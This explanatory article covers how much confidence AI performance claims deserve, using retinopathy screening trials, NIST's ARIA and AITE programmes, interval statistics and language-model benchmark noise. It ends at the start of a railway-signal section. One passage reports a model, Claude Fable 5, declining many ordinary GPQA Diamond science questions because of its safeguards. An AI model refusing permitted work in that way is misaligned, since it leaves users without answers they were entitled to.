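# Confidence in performance claims for safety-critical AI systems

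## What a performance claim says and how confidence in it is measured

A performance claim is a statement that a given version of a system reaches a given level on a given measure, for given users and conditions. Such claims matter most in safety-critical uses, where a failure can injure or kill, such as software that reads medical scans, steers a taxi or watches for railway signals. People deciding whether to accept such a system usually start from a headline number, for example "detects 87% of cases". How much confidence the number deserves depends on how many cases the testers tried, how they chose them, and how closely the test resembled the system's intended work, and the error bars reflect only part of this.

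### One claim taken apart

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result. The software uses photographs of the retina to decide whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software at ten primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

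Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a system leaves unflagged. IDx-DR left 556 of 621 unflagged, or 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects for the extra higher-risk patients the trial deliberately recruited. Neither figure means much alone, because a system that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

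"IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87%" is shorthand for a much longer claim. Changing any row of this table produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | In the trial | A different claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The software as its developer locked it before the trial | Any retrained or updated version |
| Task | Flag more than mild retinopathy, including swelling of the central retina | Flag only sight-threatening disease (37 of 38 cases) |
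| Population | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Patients over 65 only, among whom specificity was higher |
| Measure | Agreement with a specialist centre's grading of photographs | Agreement with photographs plus a depth scan of the retina (sensitivity 85.9%) |
| Threshold | Sensitivity of 85%, specificity of 82.5% | Sensitivity of 90%, which the system would have missed |
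| Conditions | Primary care offices, briefly trained staff | A laboratory dataset, on which an almost identical system reached 97% |

Small changes to the task can greatly change the performance figure. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another retinopathy program, DAIRET, on 1,051 patients at a hospital in Lodi, in northern Italy. The program flagged 110 of the 185 patients with retinopathy of any grade, a sensitivity of 59.5%. It also flagged all 25 patients whose disease was severe enough to need a specialist, a sensitivity of 100%. Both figures come from the same software, patients and photographs, and a brochure could accurately quote either.

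Changing the product matters just as much. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several retinopathy programs in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificities from 14.25% to 96.01%. The claim that "AI can screen for retinopathy" is therefore too vague to test.

A performance claim should also include any exclusions. The accuracy figures from the IDx-DR trial cover 819 of the 892 people who completed it. The software rejected 33 people's photographs as too poor to read, and another 40 people lacked a finished grade from the specialist centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results with all 40 ungraded patients counted against the system, sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

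### From benchmark to field operation

The testing context, the setting in which testers gather evidence, ranges from very artificial to fully real. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases with known answers, is at the artificial end. It costs little, anyone can repeat it, and it can test two systems on exactly the same cases. The near-twin of IDx-DR reached 97% on a benchmark, a laboratory dataset, and Abràmoff and colleagues give likely reasons for the ten-point drop in the clinic. In the laboratory, the experts who set the correct answers had looked at the same images as the software, so it could not be marked wrong for missing something the images didn't show. In the trial, experienced photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures for the experts, while the software used images taken by the office staff. The trial also took patients as they enrolled, which reduced bias from selecting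 cases.

Simulation lets testers stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, and repeat them at will. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that aircraft makers use simulation this way to limit the risk to life. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include or had already seen go wrong.

In outside validation, someone other than the developer runs the system on cases from a new place. The Indian comparison did this, but a skilled research optometrist took the pictures, which made the test easier for the software than a busy clinic would. A trial with users adds the people who will operate the system or act on its output, so it also includes problems such as blurred photographs and misread instructions. Testers still choose the sites and write the protocol in such a trial.

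Researchers have much less control over a study when a system is in field operation. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a program used on more than 600,000 patients. Ordinary practice does not provide correct diagnoses to compare against, so the researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,537 patients and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. These figures are for detecting severe disease or worse, which is a different task from IDx-DR's, so the ten-point difference between the two programs does not show that the Indian one is better.

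Other fields have long tested systems in separate stages. The US Air Force separates developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification, from operational testing, in which representative personnel use it in its planned environment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this division and concludes that it fails for AI, partly because deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and need retraining and retesting while in service. Most AI evaluation still takes place under artificial conditions. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

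### NIST's ARIA programme

In spring 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a scheme that evaluates AI applications in three contexts. In model testing, a fixed list of prompts checks whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people attack the application to try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) sets out the limits of each method, including that model testing cannot show how people interpret an output and that red teaming finds flaws without showing whether anyone encounters them in regular use.

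*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot test of seven applications from five organisations on three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning travel. These tasks stand in for riskier ones, since a chatbot that gives away the end of a series might also give away private or dangerous information. Assessors annotated 508 dialogues, and NIST (2025) published example risk scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

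The three levels of testing gave different results. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and only 2.80 in field testing. An application for the television task rose from 2.29 in model testing to 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing with ordinary users. Someone who had seen only the scripted model tests would have worried about the meal planner and been fairly unconcerned about the television application. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task, but scores for the same application can be compared across levels. In all three published examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, which is a cautious way to combine them.

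The scores have no error bars, even though the scripted list had only eight prompts for meal planning and three for the television task. NIST leaves the measurement of uncertainty to future work. ARIA's field testing is also closer to a trial with users than to field operation, because the testers follow an assigned scenario in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST has since moved towards tailored tests. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a method for organisations to build an assessment around their own objectives.

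### Sampling error and validity

Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing only some cases, and it shrinks with the square root of the number tested. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, the usual approximate margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 198 diseased patients and a sensitivity of 87%, the margin is nearly 5 percentage points either way, and testing four times as many patients would halve it.

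Validity is the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about, and a larger sample does not improve it. Testing the system nearly identical to IDx-DR on a million more images like those in the laboratory test would have made the 97% estimate extremely precise, but it would still have been about ten points too high for a primary care office.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. The guidance distinguishes between a test that doesn't measure the intended concept, which lacks construct validity, and one whose results don't carry over from test conditions to real ones, which lacks external validity.

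In the IDx-DR eye trial, a depth scan found 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the retina, but the specialist centre had recognised only 6 of them from photographs. A test that judges software against experts' readings of photographs therefore measures agreement with what an expert can see in a photograph. In the Lodi eye trial, one ophthalmologist graded the same photographs as the software and did not grade this swelling separately. The guidance recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they start, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

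Missing results can distort an estimate more than sampling error does. Fifteen patients in Lodi whom DAIRET had cleared never received a complete specialist report, so the sensitivity calculation excluded them. If all fifteen had needed a specialist, sensitivity would have been 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, instead of 100%. That is very unlikely, because such disease was rare among the other patients, but the published confidence interval does not account for the possibility.

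### Confidence and credible intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that a particular range contains the true value, though people often misread it as the latter.

For DAIRET's 25 out of 25, Vassallo and colleagues report an interval from 86.3% to 100%, calculated with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. With no failures, the lower end is the sensitivity s at which 25 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving s^25 = 0.025 gives s = 0.863. The usual approximate margin doesn't work here because p(1 − p) is zero when the observed proportion p is 1, so the formula would give a margin of zero.

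A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, but calculating it requires a prior belief as well as the data. If an analyst starts by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the software then catches 25 out of 25 cases, the 95% credible interval is about 86.8% to 99.9%. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to roughly ten earlier patients of whom the software caught eight, lowers the bottom of the interval to 84.7%. The prior matters with only 25 cases, though hardly at all with thousands, so a report should state which one the analyst chose.

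Many studies give no usable interval. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of six studies from low- and middle-income countries, could not pool their results because intervals were missing or inconsistent and basic counts were incomplete. For language models, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* notes that common ways of reporting benchmark scores can misstate their uncertainty.

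These calculations also assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one case tells us nothing about the outcome of another. Results from two eyes of one patient are not independent, because the same cataract or other disease may affect both. Vassallo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting each patient once, using one examination and the result for the worse eye. Ignoring dependence can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. If 100 patients contribute ten images each, and results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 182 independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). Running deterministic software again on the same image provides no new information, because the result is always the same.

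### Why the threshold comes first

Testers who set the pass mark after seeing the results can always find one that the system passes. A developer who chose the task after seeing the results could likewise report DAIRET's 100% and omit the 59.5%. The Lodi researchers defined disease needing a specialist beforehand and published both figures. The IDx-DR trial's thresholds of 85% and 82.5% were on record before testing, after discussion with the FDA.

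Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on how the result is compared with the threshold. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far unvalidated procedure for authorising AI systems, counts a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below a threshold fixed in advance. If only the point estimate meets the threshold, the claim is unresolved. By this standard, IDx-DR's specificity passes because its whole interval, 88.3% to 92.7%, is above 82.5%. Its sensitivity does not pass, because the estimate of 87.2% exceeds 85% but the interval starts at 81.8%. The system met its endpoint as the trial defined it, and the data ruled out the inferiority hypotheses the trial had set, but the evidence supports a sensitivity of "at least about 82%" much better than "at least 85%".

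The evidence such a rule requires must also match the scope of the claim. Srivastava limits every supported claim to the versions, population, conditions and period of the test.

### When a test finds no failures

For safety-critical systems the most welcome test result is zero failures, and readers easily take it for more than it is. Suppose a system fails on each independent trial with probability p. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

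(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing all n trials without a failure. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

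Supporting a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure. A system that failed 10% of the time would pass all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or 0.047, which is below the 0.05 threshold. With 28 trials the probability is 0.052, which is slightly too high. Srivastava gives 299 failure-free trials for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires about ten times as many trials. The 0.1% claim can still be supported after a single failure, but the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials.

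A short test without failures is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails 1% of the time will pass a 29-trial test three times out of four. A long test that allows no failures will often reject a system that meets the claim. If the claim permits a failure rate of 0.1%, a system with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing must build a system much better than the claim requires, or plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

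For Lodi, the formula gives an upper bound of 11.3% on the rate of missed cases. The published interval allows up to 13.7% because it keeps 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. DAIRET missed none of the 25 cases, but all of them were moderate. None of the 1,051 patients had severe disease, so the result does not directly measure how often DAIRET would miss it. The bound holds only for trials drawn from the operational distribution, the mix of situations that the system meets in real use. Where the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate with any feasible number of trials, developers use a safety case, a structured argument in which test results are one part of the evidence.

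### Uncertainty about a single output

All of these intervals describe a system's average performance, which does not show whether a particular patient's eyes were an easy case. Some systems attach an uncertainty to each output, either as a probability or as a prediction set. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example using images of squirrels, where the sets list possible species and objects. Researchers have also tried per-prediction guarantees on railway signals.

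Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a system attaches to its answers and how often those answers are right. A system that is right on 900 of 1,000 images could attach 90% confidence to every image and be perfectly calibrated. Another system could attach 98% to 800 images and 58% to the other 200, be right at those rates, and have the same average. The second system is far more useful because a clinic can send the 200 doubtful images to a specialist. DAIRET labels each patient "suspected" or "not suspected" without giving users a probability.

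Stated confidence needs testing like any other claim, and it can become unreliable when conditions change. The National Academies call for calibration against the situations that arise after deployment. Calibrating a simple probability takes little data. A self-driving car can do it while driving, because a pedestrian's actual path is known seconds after the prediction, whereas an eye clinic has to wait for a specialist's assessment.

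## Language-model benchmarks: what a test score supports

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers advertise these models, and buyers compare them, largely by benchmark scores. One common benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It includes only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right.

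Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70% on 1 September 2026. The gap between first and third is one and a half questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because so many now score near the top of the scale.

Benchmarks like this are cheap, easy to repeat and good for comparing systems. At the leaderboard's prices, one pass through all 198 questions costs less than $20 for the leading model, whereas the IDx-DR eye trial needed ten clinics and nearly 900 patients. A model can also answer each question again with no memory of its first attempt, which no human subject can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Stanford HAI's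 *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, notes that training methods that did better on benchmarks also tended to produce models that were better at other tasks. Difficulties arise when someone uses the score as a claim about work the model has not yet done.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things people mean by "90% on GPQA Diamond". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed list of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions, of which the list is only a sample.

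The two kinds of accuracy need different error bars. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This makes both kinds of accuracy uncertain. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because a different 198 questions might have been easier or harder.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to split the uncertainty into these two parts. Suppose a model would answer question j correctly on a share x_j of its runs. Let B be the variance of x_j between questions, and let W be the average of x_j(1 − x_j), which is the variance within a question. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard errors are:

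- benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nK))
- generalised accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n)

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. Miller works through a case in which the questions are spread evenly from impossible (x_j = 0) to certain (x_j = 1), so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On a test of 198 questions, those values give these margins:

| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
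|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±7.0 points |
| 4 | ±2.8 points | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.1 points |

More runs can make the left-hand margin arbitrarily small, but the right-hand margin cannot fall below 4.0 points without adding questions to the test, because rerunning the same questions provides no information about other questions.

Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of all the results by √n, whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, the summary that accompanied AI 800-3, the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly while their generalised accuracy did not. In these cases, one model was better on the benchmark's questions,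 but the data could not show that it would be better on a different set.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the benchmark's own questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Anyone who plans to ask a model new questions, as in almost every safety-critical use, needs to know its generalised accuracy.

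Even generalised accuracy applies to a narrower set of questions than its name suggests. The formulas treat the test questions as a random sample from a larger population, but GPQA Diamond is not a random sample of all science questions. At best, it represents questions that would have passed the same filter of experts and non-experts, and these do not include a hospital pharmacist's questions.

### Separating hard questions from inconsistent answers

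NIST's preferred tool for this work is the generalised linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields and uncommon among AI evaluators. A basic version looks like this:

Y_ijk ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + β_i − d_j, where d_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Y_ijk is 1 if model i answers question j correctly on run k, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a correct answer is p_ij. The second line uses the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p_ij between 0 and 1. α is an overall level, β_i is how far model i is above or below that level, and d_j is the difficulty of question j. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, its chance is 77% on a question one unit harder and 55% on a question two units harder.

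p_ij varies with question difficulty, and σ measures how much. Run-to-run inconsistency has no separate term because the first line already includes it. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right on some runs and wrong on others, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3. Generalised accuracy is the average of p_ij over the whole range of difficulties.

"Mixed" means combining fixed effects, which apply to particular items of interest, with random effects, which treat items as a sample. For example, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several language models answer the same yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. It gave each model and each question a fixed effect, because those were the items of interest, and each paper a random effect, because the 200 papers represented a larger set.

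NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in many languages). For generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the estimates were close to the plain averages and the intervals were narrower. The method also revealed differences between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. The language models answered each question more consistently on the table task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. For a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra runs on the logic task.

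The narrower intervals depend on assumptions. The basic equation assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for every AI model, which is false if chemistry is a weak point for one model and not for another. NIST notes that mixed models need more assumptions than plain averages but also give evaluators some ways to check them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about item response theory, a similar statistical approach that psychologists developed for exams with many candidates and fairly few questions. AI benchmarks often have few models and a great many questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters.

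### Questions that come in groups

The standard-error formulas assume independent questions, and many benchmarks break this assumption, just as ten images from one patient do. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts with the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

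SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

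The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

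### Whether one model beats another

Suppose model A answers 198 independent questions once each and gets 90% right. The standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 points, so the 95% margin is about 4 points either way. Model B gets 92%. If the two had taken different tests of this length, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and the 95% margin on B's two-point lead would be 5.6 points either way.

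Both models answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison is better. It uses the difference in score on each question, which removes much of the effect of hard and easy questions. Miller gives the formula as:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation r measures how strongly the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If r is 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 4.0 points, which is still twice B's lead.

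B's two-point lead on this test is only four questions, which is weak evidence that B is better. The evidence would be strongest if the models agreed on 194 questions and B alone answered the other four correctly. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would go the same way one time in eight. With no losses, B would need at least six wins to bring that chance below 5%. In practice, two models usually disagree in both directions, and the same lead from a split of eight to four would be weaker evidence than four to nil.

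Averaging over repeated runs can make much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run inconsistency usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. A two-point lead that is too small to detect with one run of each model might therefore be detectable with twenty.

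An outsider needs results for each question to do a paired comparison, but developers often publish only the averages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs these question-level results. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

Someone who compares twenty models with the leader of a leaderboard will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used Dunnett's test, which corrects for comparing several models with one baseline, and found no evidence of a difference between four models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This doesn't show that the five are equally good, which would have required deciding beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore and then ruling out anything larger.

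### Small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Position* that many current benchmarks are too small for this to hold. Difficult tests with expert-written answers are expensive to build, so they tend to be short. One well-known mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark has 15 problems.

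The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for any perfect score, such as 20 correct answers out of 20 or the DAIRET eye program's 25 out of 25. For 20 out of 20, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, which follows from the zero-failure bound. For 19 out of 20, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from models whose true accuracy they had set. The usual "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

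They recommend two replacements, each of which takes a line or two of code: the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well near 0% and 100%, and a credible interval that starts from a uniform prior. For a score of 20 out of 20, both have a lower end of 83.9%. When small tests also have grouped questions, Miller's clustered errors fail too, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals in the simulations.

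The objection makes little practical difference on a test as long as GPQA Diamond. For a score of 90%, the usual interval is 85.8% to 94.2% and the Wilson interval is 85.0% to 93.4%. The choice of interval matters much more when a developer splits a long benchmark into small categories and reports a score for each, or when a safety team runs a few dozen expensive tests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of questions, but they see little reason to keep it, since theirs is no harder to use and does no worse at that size.

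### The same task five times

Someone who relies on a system for a particular job may care less about its average score than about whether it will do that job successfully again. This consistency matters especially for agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on two benchmarks, running every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They assessed the agents with twelve measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. The group's submission to NIST, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026), covers 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and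 the later conference paper covers 15 models.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and one with three in five scores 0.04. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

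Two agents can have the same accuracy on a benchmark, say 80%, but differ in consistency. One might always fail on the same fifth of the tasks, which its operators can learn to keep away from it. The other might have an 80% chance of success on every task, so no task is safe to give it, and it would complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

Consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word selection wherever a model allowed it. Small numerical differences in how busy servers process a request can still change an answer. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when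 the researchers reworded the instructions.

These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of agent software, so other set-ups might give better or worse results. They are still a good reason not to treat a rising accuracy score as evidence of dependability. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the required reliability should depend on who checks the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

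Their study also shows how errors in a test can distort its results. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those tasks, and calibration was better too, because agents that were confident and correct were no longer marked wrong.

### Questions the model has already seen

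Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmark questions and answers also appear. A model that has seen a question in training may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. If a model would get 80% on fresh questions but has memorised the answers to half of a 198-question test, it will score about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. That interval excludes the model's 80% accuracy on fresh questions, and it is narrower than the interval for a score of 80% would be.

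OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second version of the test using flaws from the previous three months.

An April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, suggests how much the choice of test can matter. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as American models then two months old. On CAISI's set, which included unpublished tests, it looked more like a model eight months old. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI programming test, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

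This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model had memorised anything. CAISI reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond result, and PortBench measures a different skill. A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its own list of benchmarks in advance.

NIST's broader response is a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the road map that NIST (2026) published in July, data owners provide test data that nobody else has, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests, so the developers never see the questions. The results will include the model, dataset, measure and uncertainty. AITE started with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video. Language tasks are planned for later.

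Withholding the data prevents leakage, but it does not make the test resemble real work. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though NIST hopes some generalisation will become possible once AITE has many more datasets.

### What the score measures

How evaluators count refusals can affect a score far more than sampling error does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined many GPQA Diamond questions because of its safeguards. Vals AI passed those questions to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined score was 93.18%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as wrong answers lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The sampling margin on either score is at most 7 points. Both scores are correct, but they describe different products, because only the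 first includes a substitute model for declined questions.

Grading can introduce errors too. Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use another language model as the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the common shortcuts. If the judge favours a certain style, adding questions makes the result look more certain without removing the bias. The paper recommends correcting for the bias with a sample of human grades.

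The name people give to an ability can also overstate what a test measured. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which it cannot. The share of GPQA Diamond questions that a model answers correctly is a criterion, while "graduate-level reasoning" is a construct. Stanford HAI uses GPQA as its example of a respected benchmark that people cite for inflated claims about reasoning, and it advises readers to compare a developer's claims with what the developer tested.

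In NIST's mixed models, the difficulty of a GPQA Diamond question for the 22 language models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. Either different questions are hard for models than for people, or the writers judged difficulty badly. In both cases, the result is some evidence that the label "graduate-level" is a poor guide to what a model's score implies about other graduate-level work.

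### From a score to a use

Most decisions depend on a chain of claims. For example, someone might argue that a model scores well on legal questions, so it can reason about law; that a product containing the model will therefore write good legal research; that lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes; and that clients will therefore be safe. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step doesn't automatically support the conclusion. One study may test a model on questions that come with the relevant legal text, while another may test a product that searches for the law itself, with a lawyer checking the result. Although both studies concern legal work, the second doesn't start from anything the first measured.

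Reynolds applies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations always fit several rules, which agree on the cases seen so far but differ on the next one. Success on a legal benchmark fits both "can reason about law" and "can answer questions about a text it has been given". More questions of the same type cannot distinguish between these explanations, however narrow the confidence interval becomes. Evaluators can distinguish between them by varying the suspect feature, for instance by removing the legal text.

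He proposes auditing each point in the chain where one study relies on another. The analyst writes down what the first study tested and what the next one assumes, then checks whether they match in the system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Where they differ, further evidence is needed. A single average can also make a later step impossible. A law firm that needs to know how often the model fails on one type of request cannot work that out from an overall score of 90%, which is another reason to publish results question by question.

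An obvious objection to the audit is that specialists in educational testing have long required evidence for every assumption behind the use of a score. Reynolds accepts this and presents the audit as a way to apply the requirement when developers, evaluators and users each hold part of the evidence. The worked legal case in his paper uses hypothetical results, so there is not yet evidence that the audit catches errors a careful reader would miss. Such errors do occur in practice. For example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because of how they had built them, and independent researchers then found invented answers on more than 17% of queries.

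A firm can also test its own lawyers with the product on a sample of its own cases, instead of relying on the chain. If that study is sound, the firm may not need the benchmark score.

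## Railway signal detection: error rates stated for each prediction

Software that acts on a single camera image needs some limit on how wrong its output for that image may be, and an interval around its average score does not provide one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, widens each prediction so that a chosen share of them, such as 95%, contain the truth.

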